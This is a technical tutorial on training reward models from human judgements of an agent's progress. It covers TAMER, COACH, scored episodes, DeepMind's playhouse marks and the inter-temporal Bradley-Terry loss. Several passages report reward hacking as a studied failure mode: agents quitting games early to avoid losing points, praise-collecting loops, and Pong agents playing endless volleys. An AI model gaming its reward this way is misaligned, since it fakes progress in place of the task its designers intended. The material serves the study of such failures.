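# Learning a reward model from expert judgements of an agent's progress toward a stated objective

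## Judging behaviour instead of demonstrating it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions pay off. The program is the agent, and whatever it acts on (a board game, a kitchen, a computer desktop) is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network, and one recorded stretch of acting from start to end is an episode. Along with the observations comes a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, a study of learned rewards for robots, write the quantity that training should maximise as

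$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The formula doesn't specify where $r_t$ comes from. The environment determines what the agent can do and what happens as a result, but someone has to design the reward, as Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In an Atari game, the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks that people give one another have no score.

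Instead of demonstrating a task, people can watch an agent attempt it and record whether the agent is getting closer to a stated objective. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict these judgements, and its output serves as the agent's reward. Much of the method's appeal is that the people don't need to be able to perform the task themselves.

### A request with no score

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, uses the example "Set a cup down near you". A programmer writing a reward for this instruction would need code that recognises the request in all its wordings ("put that mug by me"), accepts the many ways of fulfilling it, and ignores the colour of the cup. The programmer would also have to define "near", and a fixed distance won't work,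 because half a metre away is fine on the table but not behind the sofa. *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), DeepMind's plain-language account of the same project, gives the example of a request to put a ball close to a box. A program that rewards small distances will favour putting the ball inside the box, but the speaker almost certainly wanted it next to the box.

Narrow versions of such requests can be scripted. Abramson's team wrote six for its simulated playhouse, such as "Put X next to Y", with machine-generated object names and a hard-coded check for success. Agents trained on those checks did well on the six tests but poorly when people graded them on 162 situations from live sessions, in which participants were told to give the agent requests and questions they thought it would struggle with. The team suspects that a handful of scripted tasks does not prepare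 an agent for the variety of real requests.

### Where a goal can come from

A hand-written reward works best where progress is easy to measure. The standard reward for a simulated walking robot, for example, adds up survival and forward movement and subtracts a penalty for effort. Problems arise when success is rare or hard to measure. An agent rewarded only for final success learns slowly, so designers add rewards for intermediate behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how the agent then earns reward for things that usually accompany the goal but have no value in themselves. Sometimes the agent finds a loophole in the reward, which researchers call reward hacking. The survey mentions agents that quit a game early because they lost points by staying in it.

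Learning from demonstrations avoids the need to program a reward by hand. In behavioural cloning, a policy learns to copy the actions of a person performing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be the best choice, then trains a policy on that reward. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, so singling one out requires further assumptions.

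Methods that learn from demonstrations need somebody who can do the task well, and they struggle to outperform that person. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Some robots are also too hard for a person to control well enough to give a demonstration. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape.

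Their paper, from OpenAI and DeepMind, is the usual reference for the alternative. It asks for a method that can teach tasks for which people "can only *recognize* the desired behavior". The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A person compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which looked better; 900 such comparisons took less than an hour. Nobody supplied a demonstration, and the researchers say that it is unclear how one would write the reward by hand. (Their evidence for the backflip is video of the robot repeating it, since there was no score to report.)

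The network is needed because agents of this kind require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to watch and reward directly. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and the network scored the rest.

A judgement carries less information than a demonstration. It indicates whether something went well or badly, but the agent has to find the right movements by itself. An untrained agent may never do anything that deserves a good mark. DeepMind's playhouse agents moved randomly and talked nonsense until they had learned to imitate human players, and people could hardly give feedback on that. Researchers therefore often combine judgements with demonstrations. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) did so on nine Atari games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, and Abramson's team cloned human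 behaviour first and kept cloning it while using judgements to improve the agent. Combining the two is sensible engineering, but it makes it harder to tell what the judgements alone achieved.

### When judging is easier than doing

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes this technique as an approach to AI alignment, which it defines as the problem of creating agents that behave as their users intend. A reward model learns from the user's feedback what the agent should achieve, and reinforcement learning works out how to achieve it. This separation lets developers examine the learned objective apart from the behaviour, and swap in a stronger agent without collecting all the feedback again. The user also doesn't have to solve the credit assignment problem, which is to work out which earlier actions contributed to a good outcome.

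The proposal depends on the explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Its proponents draw formal support from complexity theory. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time, while checking a proposed trip is quick. This problem belongs to the class NP, and most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems much harder to solve than to check.

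I would not lean on that analogy, one is tempted to say, and the reason is simple enough.

NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so any gap between solving and checking within NP is little evidence about tasks in general. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

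Leike has since given everyday examples of his own in which judging a result is harder than producing it. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he notes that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and that signing one's name is easier than telling whether a scribble is one's signature. He still claims that evaluation is easier than generation in academic research, including alignment research. The 2018 paper acknowledges another exception, yes-or-no questions, where a person who can't answer the question can't grade an answer to it either. It argues that evaluation becomes the easier task again if the user also asks for an explanation.

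Judging progress is harder than judging outcomes, and the assumption covers only outcomes. Anyone can see that a cup is now on the table. But a rater can tell halfway through that the agent is getting closer only if they know which intermediate steps lead there, so the human has to solve part of the credit assignment problem. Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that if raters regularly mark an action as a setback, the agent may avoid it even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

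People cannot judge progress or outcomes on some tasks without help. Leike and colleagues give the examples of machine code, corporate networks and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. They propose recursive reward modelling, in which people first train agents on narrower tasks, then use those agents to help evaluate the next one. A person grading a machine-written novel, for example, might get a plot summary and a spelling check from agents trained on earlier judgements. Whether the agents' mistakes accumulate from one level to the next was an open question in 2018.

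Later work gives some reason for caution. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which assisting human judges brought no overall advantage over simply consulting the model under evaluation, though that model was already highly accurate, which left little room for improvement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that such schemes assume one person can judge each piece of a task clearly and correctly, whereas experts may still disagree about the pieces of a fuzzy research question. Splitting the task still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it premature to rank recursive reward modelling against its alternatives for agents in production.

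### The procedure in five steps

The playhouse project shows the whole cycle.

1. Record agents acting. People gave instructions or asked questions, an agent that had learned by imitation tried to comply, and the system stored the video and the dialogue.
2. Collect judgements. Raters watched recordings and marked moments of progress and setback. Other projects use comparisons, ratings or curves.
3. Fit the reward model. The team trained a network to agree with the marks, using what it calls an inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model, which ranks two moments of the same episode by the marks between them.
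4. Train the policy on the network's score. The agent practised in the simulator on replayed human instructions, with the reward model in the place of the rater.
5. Judge the new policy. People gave the retrained agent fresh instructions and said whether it had succeeded.

The new recordings can then be used in another round. Judging the new policy matters because the network's score tends to rise during training whether or not the behaviour improves. Abramson and colleagues describe their reward model as local, meaning that it gives useful scores for behaviour close to what the raters saw, but training moves the agent away from that behaviour. Christiano and colleagues demonstrated the problem in the game of Pong by using only comparisons from the beginning of training, which a program generated from the true game score. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any,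 and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. They addressed this by running the steps in parallel, so that fresh comparisons arrived while the policy was changing.

### Two meanings of "never demonstrated"

A claim that an agent learned a task nobody demonstrated can mean two different things. The task may be judged-only, meaning that raters judged attempts at it but nobody demonstrated it. Or it may be new, meaning that the reward model was trained on neither judgements nor demonstrations of it.

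Hopper's backflip had to be learned from judgements alone because the 2017 reward network received only the robot's observations and actions. The human judge was given the objective in words, but the network was not. If the objective changed to a front flip, the same network would still score backflips, so each new task needs its own judgements and training run.

A network has to read the objective as an input to score a new task, because the same observation can mean different amounts of progress under different tasks, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. A gripper holding a cup in the air is halfway through "put the cup on the shelf" but has already failed at "leave the cup where it is". Most of the reward models in the survey take the objective in language. Lee and colleagues create training data by keeping the video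 of a successful episode and changing the instruction, so that the same footage becomes an example of failure or a near miss. A network that ignored the instruction could not score both versions correctly.

A reward model must read the objective to score new tasks, but reading it does not guarantee a sensible score. Even when a model scores unfamiliar tasks well, this is not always evidence for learning from judgements. *TOPReward* (2026) uses as its reward the probability that a pretrained video-language model assigns to the instructed task being complete. The score responds to the instruction without any reward-model training or progress labels, so any competence it has comes from pretraining. *RoboReward* did train its models on progress scores, but generated most of these automatically from recordings of successful demonstrations. Neither result tests whether people's judgements on some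 tasks carry over to others.

Researchers' surprise is also poor evidence that a behaviour is new. DeepMind reports that its playhouse agents could build rows of objects in two alternating colours, which the researchers had not anticipated. But hundreds of participants had invented the tasks, so this one may well have been in the training data. One would have to search the recordings to know whether it was new.

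### Who the experts are

Few of the people who gave these judgements were experts in the ordinary sense. Christiano and colleagues say they worked with non-experts. Their contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers themselves judged two of the standard robot tasks, as well as the backflip and the other novel behaviours, so the most striking 2017 results that relied only on judgements came from people who knew the algorithm well. Abramson's team used raters who followed written instructions on what counts as progress or a mistake.

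Almost anyone can tell whether an agent is making progress on a backflip or a task with cups. Recognising progress on machine code or a research paper takes training, and even trained people disagree. We can infer little from the results with annotators in a virtual playhouse about how consistent such specialists would be, or how many hours of their time a reward model would need.

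## What experts record when they judge an agent

An expert can record a judgement as a key press, a number from 1 to 10 or a click on a video timeline, and a network learns something different from each. In the early systems, a person watched the agent live and praised or scolded it as it acted, much as one trains a dog.

### Praise and blame while the agent acts

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced the TAMER framework, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". The rater, whom this literature calls the trainer, watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent keeps a model $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the feedback $h$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and it always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. After each press, it uses the error $h-\hat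 H(s,a)$ to correct the model. It makes no correction when the trainer presses neither key, since the trainer may have looked away or left because the agent was good enough.

People react late, which matters if the agent acts quickly. This caused little trouble in Tetris, because the agent placed fewer than one piece per second and trainers could judge each placement separately. In the second test, Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to climb out, and it chose an action about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone therefore spread each key press over the recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the trainer meant each one. They assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely, so a press at the very end of a step gives that step no credit, the step before it a quarter, and the two steps before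 that three eighths each.

Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained cars; at least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game. Most algorithms that learned from the game's own score had learned nothing by then, although the best went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. It is unclear whether the trainers or the agent's simple linear model limited the agent's performance.

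Before the AI students and postdocs trained the car, Knox and Stone had them drive it until they had a clear idea of the fastest route to the goal. This was meant to keep them from settling for an agent that merely reached it. These trainers gave the agent no demonstrations, but they learned to judge the task by doing it, so their results are weak evidence about experts who cannot do it. Tetris trainers received different written instructions. If the agent wasn't doing what they wanted, they were to scold it more often until it did, then reward that move heavily. When a trainer follows this advice, the strength of the feedback depends on the agent's recent behavior as well as the move itself.

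### Reward, value or advantage

Reinforcement learning has three quantities that a "+1" from a trainer might stand for. It could be a reward, which the agent should add up over time. It could be a value, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which already includes everything expected to follow from the action when the agent continues with its policy $\pi$. Or it could be an advantage,

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

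where $V^\pi(s)$ is the average value of what the agent currently does in situation $s$. The advantage is positive when an action beats the agent's usual behaviour, even if the action is mediocre.

TAMER treats the trainer's feedback as a value, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the consequences and the agent doesn't need to look ahead. Knox and Stone's recipe for turning an ordinary reward learner into a TAMER agent therefore starts by setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argued for treating feedback as an advantage instead, and they based the COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) algorithm on that interpretation.

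In an invented example, a robot fetching a cup can stand still, take the long way or take the short way, and these are worth 0, 6 and 10. The trainer's feedback follows the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of the robot's current behaviour. At first the robot nearly always stands still, so its average is near 0, and the long way gets about +6 and the short way about +10. Later the robot takes the short way nine times in ten and otherwise stands still, so its average is 9. The short way now gets only +1, and the long way gets −3.

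- **Read as reward,** the numbers invite the robot to collect praise. If it can start along the long way, slip back unnoticed and start again, two false starts bring in 12, which beats 10 for fetching the cup. MacGlashan and colleagues call such loops positive reward cycles and cite earlier work that ran into them.
- **Read as value,** the early feedback works well, because the robot predicts 10 for the short way and chooses it. But as the praise fades to +1, each press drags that prediction down. Once it drops below 6, the robot goes back to the long way, until the trainer scolds it. Ignoring silence doesn't help here, since faint praise is still a press.
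- **Read as advantage,** each piece of feedback raises or lowers the probability of the action the robot has just taken. A +1 still favours the short way slightly, a −3 discourages the long way, and no feedback leaves the policy alone.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people give feedback of this third kind by having crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk train a virtual dog to cross a grid without stepping on certain cells. After every step, the workers moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats). The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two episodes it behaved badly, tolerably or well, depending on the group, and in the third it always took the same tolerable route. Workers gave the first step of that route an average of 9.8 if they had seen the dog behave badly, −18.3 if they had seen it behave tolerably, and −10.8 if they had seen it behave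 well.

So the same action can earn praise or blame depending on what came before, and a model that assumes a fixed grade per action does not describe these raters. Their feedback fits advantage less closely than the sign change suggests, though. When the dog repeated its tolerable route, the advantage of its first step was zero because its behavior had not changed, yet workers punished it. They seem to have been annoyed that it had failed to improve.

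In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later examined whether one algorithm could learn from three kinds of trainer: those who give one-step rewards, those who give advantages, and those who give 1 if the action matches the policy they have in mind and 0 otherwise. COACH can learn suboptimal behaviour from all three, partly because it does not discount later steps. Their variant adds the discount and credits every action with the feedback that arrives afterwards in the episode. For rewards, this sum is exactly what the agent needs. For advantages, the later terms average to zero under the current policy, so including them adds noise but no bias. For the third kind of trainer, the agent gets the largest possible total only by matching the trainer's intended policy at every step.

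The proof holds only if the trainer applies one scheme consistently, and it guarantees only a local optimum or a saddle point (a flat spot where learning can stall). Shah and colleagues also note behavioural evidence that people don't typically give one-step rewards, the scheme that standard reinforcement learning would assume.

Experts can also judge situations instead of actions. In Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016), *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, a driving instructor labelled images from a racing game as good or bad, and a network learned to turn an image into a reward between −1 and 1. The requirement to stay in the second lane from the right came only from these labels, because the instructor had ignored the lane markings while demonstrating. The approach suits lane keeping because one image shows whether the car is in its lane. It would suit fetching a cup less well,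 since an empty hand looks the same before the robot has picked up the cup and after it has dropped it out of view.

### One score for a whole episode

A live trainer has to be present while the agent learns, but an expert who gives each finished episode a single score can do so months later, even if the agent no longer exists. *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Geist and colleagues, 2016) presents this as the main advantage of its method, because a company can have an expert score both good and bad episodes from the logs of a system already in use. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, 2016) describes this use of scores as changing the expert's role from demonstrator to judge.

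The difficulty is getting from one score to a reward for every moment. El Asri and colleagues assume that the expert's score $v$ for an episode $s_0,\dots,s_T$ is a noisy sum of rewards,

$$v=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r(s_t)+\eta,\qquad r(s)=\theta^\top\phi(s),$$

where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of the state, $\theta$ holds the weights to be learned, and $\eta$ is the expert's error. Finding $\theta$ is then ordinary linear regression. The score cannot simply go to the last state as its reward, because two episodes can earn similar scores and end in the same place after very different journeys.

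If an episode passes through states A and B and scores 6, with no discounting or error, the score doesn't determine the reward for each state. The reward could be 6 for A and 0 for B, or 3 for each. A second episode that passes through only A and scores 1 shows that A is worth 1 and B is worth 5. If A and B always occur together, however, more episodes don't help, and the regression has no unique solution. Adding a penalty can make it produce one, but the division of credit then depends on the penalty rather than on the expert's judgement. These calculations also assume that the score is a sum of rewards, which isn't true if the expert lets one serious mistake ruin the whole episode.

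Burchfiel proves that finding a policy whose episodes would be the most informative to score is strongly NP-hard. In practice, researchers who want to separate the candidate reward models efficiently have to use approximations or existing logs.

El Asri and colleagues compared scores with demonstrations on randomly generated problems, using artificial scores rounded to whole numbers. With 500 episodes, one standard method for learning from demonstrations needed a demonstrator who acted optimally in about 80% of states to match the scored episodes, and another needed about 55%. Scores were therefore more useful than demonstrations when the demonstrator was poor, but less useful when the demonstrator was nearly perfect.

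Their practical test was a telephone-style system for booking appointments. Users, who were not presented as experts, held 1,734 real dialogues with such a system and rated each from 1 to 10. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the rating from the number of turns, speech-recognition failures, recognition confidence and task completion. They used this formula to score simulated dialogues and learned the reward from those scored dialogues. The resulting policy raised the predicted rating from 8.27 to 8.45 and cut the average dialogue from 6.5 turns to 4.8. Task completion, which measured how well the chosen slot suited both sides, fell from 0.88 to 0.79.

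That may be a fair trade, since people dislike long calls. But the real users rated only the original dialogues. The higher rating for the new ones is the formula's prediction, and the policy was trained on a reward derived from that same formula.

### Marks on a recording

In DeepMind's playhouse project, raters judged recordings, as with scored episodes, but attached each judgement to a specific moment in the recording, as live trainers do. The appendix to *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the procedure.

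Raters saw video recorded from the agent's point of view and the dialogue between the agent and the person instructing it. They moved the mouse left or right to scan backwards and forwards through the episode, and clicked to mark a moment as positive or negative. Their reaction time did not matter because they could go back to the exact frame. Unlike a live trainer, they could also see how an attempt ended and then return to the moment where it went wrong.

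The instructions asked for a positive mark when the agent completed an instruction or did something that brought it closer to completing it. A negative mark was for a clear mistake or for anything irrelevant to the instruction. The worked example was "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom":

| Positive mark | Negative mark |
|---|---|
| The agent picks up the orange duck | The agent picks up some other object |
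| It moves into the bedroom | It wanders into a different room |
| It places the duck on the shelf | It puts the duck somewhere other than the shelf |
| | It says random, irrelevant words |
| | It knocks over other objects in the room |

The last negative example goes beyond the instruction, which doesn't mention other objects. Raters were applying ordinary expectations about how to behave in a bedroom, which a scripted check for "duck on shelf" would miss. If the duck is in the kitchen and the agent walks into the bedroom without it, two careful raters could reasonably mark the moment differently, because moving into the bedroom is on the positive list but takes the agent further from the duck.

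The rule for speech was stricter, and raters marked every utterance by the agent, positively if it was correct and relevant and negatively if not. If a purple rocket is in the room and the person asks whether there is one, "yes" gets a positive mark and "no" a negative one. An utterance can get a positive mark without completing anything. If an agent is told to put the ball in the box and asks whether the person means the white one or the red one, it deserves a positive mark because the question is relevant. If the person answers and the agent then replies "Three beds", it deserves a negative one.

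The project collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 marks per five-minute episode. The recordings total roughly 30,000 hours if every episode ran its full length. Some episodes showed an agent working alone. Others showed two people, one carrying out the other's instructions, which supplied long stretches of good behaviour. In others, a second person watched the agent and took over the controls when it failed, which supplied mistakes followed by their corrections. The reward model therefore learned partly from judgements of human performances.

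Each mark records a sign and a time but not a size, so picking up the duck counts as much as putting it on the shelf. The researchers accept this as a limitation and suspect that raters favour local judgements because they are easier to make. Judging longer stretches would capture more long-term consequences but yield fewer judgements per hour of video.

### Why the raters did not compare episodes

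The DeepMind team decided against pairwise comparisons of the kind that Christiano and colleagues had collected. Each playhouse episode had its own room layout, conversation and tasks, and the team likened comparing two episodes to comparing apples with oranges. A rater could choose between an agent that counted the chairs correctly but dropped a teddy bear and one that built half a tower, though the choice would be weak evidence of either agent's progress.

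With text the problem rarely arises, because a language model can answer the same prompt twice. The equivalent in the playhouse would be to fix the starting conditions and have the person repeat the interaction. The team argued against this because robots and many other systems are hard to return to the same starting state, and long interactions diverge anyway as the person responds to what the agent does.

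The marks avoid this problem because the reward model uses them to rank moments within a single episode, where the room, the instruction and the speaker stay the same. However, the marks provide no direct judgement of whether one whole episode was better than another.

### How far raters agree

Most playhouse episodes had a single rater. The average was 1.2, so at most about a fifth of the episodes can have had more than one. The paper illustrates its data with an episode that six people marked, but it does not describe the raters' background. Its five million marks are plenty for training a network, but it does not report how often raters agreed on where to place them.

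The virtual dog study is a rare direct measure of disagreement, because everyone in a group judged the same step after the same history. The standard deviation of the answers was between 21 and 25 points on the 100-point slider. Among workers who had seen the bad dog, the median was 24 but the mean was only 9.8, so a minority must have scored the step far lower than the rest. Some of this spread probably reflects differences in how people use a slider. Recording only a positive or negative mark would hide those differences, but it would still show when one person praised the dog and another scolded it.

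Disagreement is less harmful if it is random. In El Asri and colleagues' analysis, the main term of the bound on the reward's error is proportional to $\sigma^2 d/n$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the scores, $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of scored episodes. If the noise doubles, experts must score four times as many episodes for the same guarantee. But the analysis assumes errors that average to zero. If most raters make the same mistake, such as marking a necessary detour as a setback, adding raters who share it will reinforce the mistake in the network's predictions.

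Trainers also differ in how well they teach. In Mountain Car, the five best trainers produced agents that consistently beat the conventional learning algorithm, while agents from the five worst did somewhat worse than the better-tuned version of that algorithm. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or marginally better. The sample is very small, but it doesn't suggest that technical training makes someone a better judge of an agent at this task.

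Recent reviews treat the choice of judgement as a design decision. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback along nine dimensions, including its intent, its granularity in time and the number of options the person chooses from. It also proposes seven measures of quality, including expressiveness, precision and how little mental effort the feedback takes. These measures can conflict, since a comparison is easy to give but conveys little. Metz and colleagues consider pairwise comparison "a very limited way to provide feedback" and want systems to accept several kinds. Zhang and colleagues, writing about robots in 2026, are more sympathetic to comparisons, which they say are often easier to obtain than calibrated scores. They describe dense manual annotation as costly and subjective, especially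 for long tasks with several valid solutions.

I think the two positions are compatible, since one is about how much information a judgement gives and the other is about how hard it is to get. A team with cheap raters and an expensive agent might reasonably choose comparisons, while a team with a few hours of a surgeon's time would want more information from each judgement. The table also lists two forms of judgement that robotics researchers use, sketched curves and stage boundaries.

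| Form of judgement | What the rater records | Cost | What it leaves ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live praise or blame (TAMER, COACH) | A key press or slider value during the action | The rater must watch in real time | Which action the rater meant; whether the number is a reward, a value or an advantage; what silence means |
| Label on a situation (Hilleli and El-Yaniv) | "Good" or "bad" for one image | Grows with the number of images | How the agent got there and what it should do next |
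| Score for an episode (El Asri and colleagues) | One number at the end | One viewing; works on old logs | Which moment earned the score |
| Marks in time (DeepMind) | A positive or negative click at a chosen moment | About 14 clicks per five-minute episode, plus viewing | How much each event mattered; whether an unmarked stretch was uneventful or the rater missed something |
| Comparison of clips (Christiano and colleagues) | Which of two is better | A few seconds for short clips; the clips must be comparable | By how much, and because of which moment |
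| Sketched curve | A rough line of progress over the episode | More than one score, less than a label on every frame | Whether two raters mean the same thing by the same height |
| Success point or stage boundaries | The moments when the task or a stage of it is complete | A few labels per episode | What happened between the boundaries |

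## How a network learns a progress score from marks in time

A positive mark records that the agent did something useful at one moment of one episode. Reinforcement learning needs a reward at every moment, including in episodes that no rater has watched. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's playhouse team trained a network to keep a running score for the episode so far, called the utility. They trained it to raise the utility across a positive mark and lower it across a negative one. The agent's reward at each moment is the change in utility since the previous moment.

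The team calls this an inter-temporal Bradley-Terry (IBT) model. Economists use "inter-temporal" to describe choices between outcomes at different times. The Bradley-Terry model is a 1952 formula for ranking things by paired comparisons, such as sports teams by their match results.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

The formula gives each competitor a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. A team of strength 3 should beat a team of strength 1 three times in four. It is more convenient to work with scores that can take any value, so statisticians write $p=e^r$, which gives

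$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad\text{where}\quad\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number, here the difference between two scores, into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because the differences stay the same.

To fit the scores, one looks for values that make the observed results as probable as possible. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, derives the usual loss for one comparison from this principle:

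$$L=-\ln\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred item scores 1 higher than the other, 0.69 if their scores are equal, and 1.31 if the preferred item scores 1 lower. The IBT model compares two moments of the same episode, with utilities $U_1$ and $U_2$, and the probability that moment 2 is preferable to moment 1 is $\sigma(U_2-U_1)$.

A sports league can estimate a separate score for each team because every team plays many matches. Public chatbot rankings work the same way. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites one with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. But each moment in a playhouse episode occurs only once, so a score for that moment alone would be useless in the next episode. A network therefore has to compute the score from what the agent saw and heard,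 much as an analyst might rate a new team from its players and budget.

Sun and colleagues prove that a network can learn the right preference probabilities in this way as the number of comparisons grows, provided that the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the network's inputs and training gets close to the best fit. They also explain that the formula assumes each item has a fixed true utility, to which each rater adds a personal bias. It further assumes that the difference between a rater's biases toward two items follows a logistic distribution, independently for each comparison. If the differences follow a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's older formula, which behaves in much the same way.

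### From marks to pairs of moments

The playhouse raters clicked on events and were not asked to choose between pairs of moments. Abramson and colleagues inferred those preferences, taking a positive click at a later moment to mean that the rater preferred it to an earlier one. This seems reasonable, since the raters had been told to mark progress. Kaufmann and colleagues group such inter-temporal preferences with reward sketching, in which a person draws a curve of progress over the episode, because both compare states within a single recording.

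The appendix to the 2022 paper gives the training procedure as pseudocode:

1. Draw an episode and its marks from the dataset. (In practice the team used batches of 96.)
2. Choose two moments, $t_1$ and a later $t_2$. Compute $U_1$ from everything up to $t_1$ and $U_2$ from everything up to $t_2$.
3. Check which marks lie between them and apply the matching loss from the table below.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss, and repeat for all other pairs of moments in the episode.

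| Marks between the two moments | Loss | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Only positive | $-\ln\sigma(U_2-U_1)$ | Raises the later utility relative to the earlier one |
| Only negative | $-\ln\sigma(U_1-U_2)$ | Lowers the later utility relative to the earlier one |
| None | $C\,(U_2-U_1)^2$ | Pulls the two utilities together |
| Both positive and negative | None | The procedure skips the pair |

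(The equation in the body of the paper has a different form. It lacks the minus sign and has no term for unmarked spans. Minimising it as printed would still rank moments in the right order, but it would favour larger and larger gaps without limit.)

Skipping mixed spans makes sense because the marks in them don't show whether the rater thinks the agent is better off at the end than at the start, as when it picks up the duck and then wanders into the wrong room. But skipping them leaves few long spans in an episode where good and bad marks alternate, so the network has to learn how the end compares with the beginning from a chain of shorter comparisons.

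A few marks produce a very large number of pairs. According to *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), which describes the cloned agent behind this work, the agent received 3.75 observations per second. At that rate, a five-minute episode has 1,125 moments and more than 630,000 pairs, all labelled by about 14 clicks. These pairs are far from independent, because one careless click mislabels every pair of moments with that click and no other mark between them. The assumption of independent errors in Sun and colleagues' derivation therefore fits this data poorly, and the number of pairs greatly overstates how much the raters contributed.

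The penalty for unmarked spans trains the IBT model to treat the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing important happened, whereas Knox and Stone's TAMER learned nothing when the trainer pressed no key. The utility stays nearly flat between events, which concentrates the reward on a few moments. DeepMind similarly criticizes imitation learning for giving every moment equal importance. However, if raters regularly overlook a useful step, the penalty trains the network to give that step no value. The constant $C$ sets the strength of this effect, but the paper doesn't report its value.

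Raters could also scan ahead before they clicked, but the network computes $U_1$ and $U_2$ without information about later events. A rater may mark a turn down a corridor as a mistake after watching the agent get lost there. At the moment of the turn, the network can only estimate how often raters give similar turns a negative mark.

None of the losses compares moments from different episodes, so raising the utility by 10 points throughout one episode would leave its losses unchanged. This fits DeepMind's view that people cannot sensibly compare two unrelated interactions. For text, however, Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt and argue that comparisons across prompts can teach a reward model more. Their argument concerns what a network can learn from such comparisons, while DeepMind's objection is that raters would struggle to make them.

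### The orange duck in numbers

The following example uses an instruction from the raters' guidelines, "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom". The agent picks up the duck, takes a wrong turn, finds the bedroom and puts the duck on the shelf. The marks follow the guidelines, but the utilities are invented.

| Moment | Mark | Utility | Change since the previous row | Loss on that span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
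| Start | | 0 | | |
| Picks up the duck | Positive | 1.2 | +1.2 | 0.263 |
| Enters the wrong room | Negative | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.403 |
| Enters the bedroom | Positive | 1.1 | +0.6 | 0.437 |
| Puts the duck on the shelf | Positive | 2.6 | +1.5 | 0.201 |

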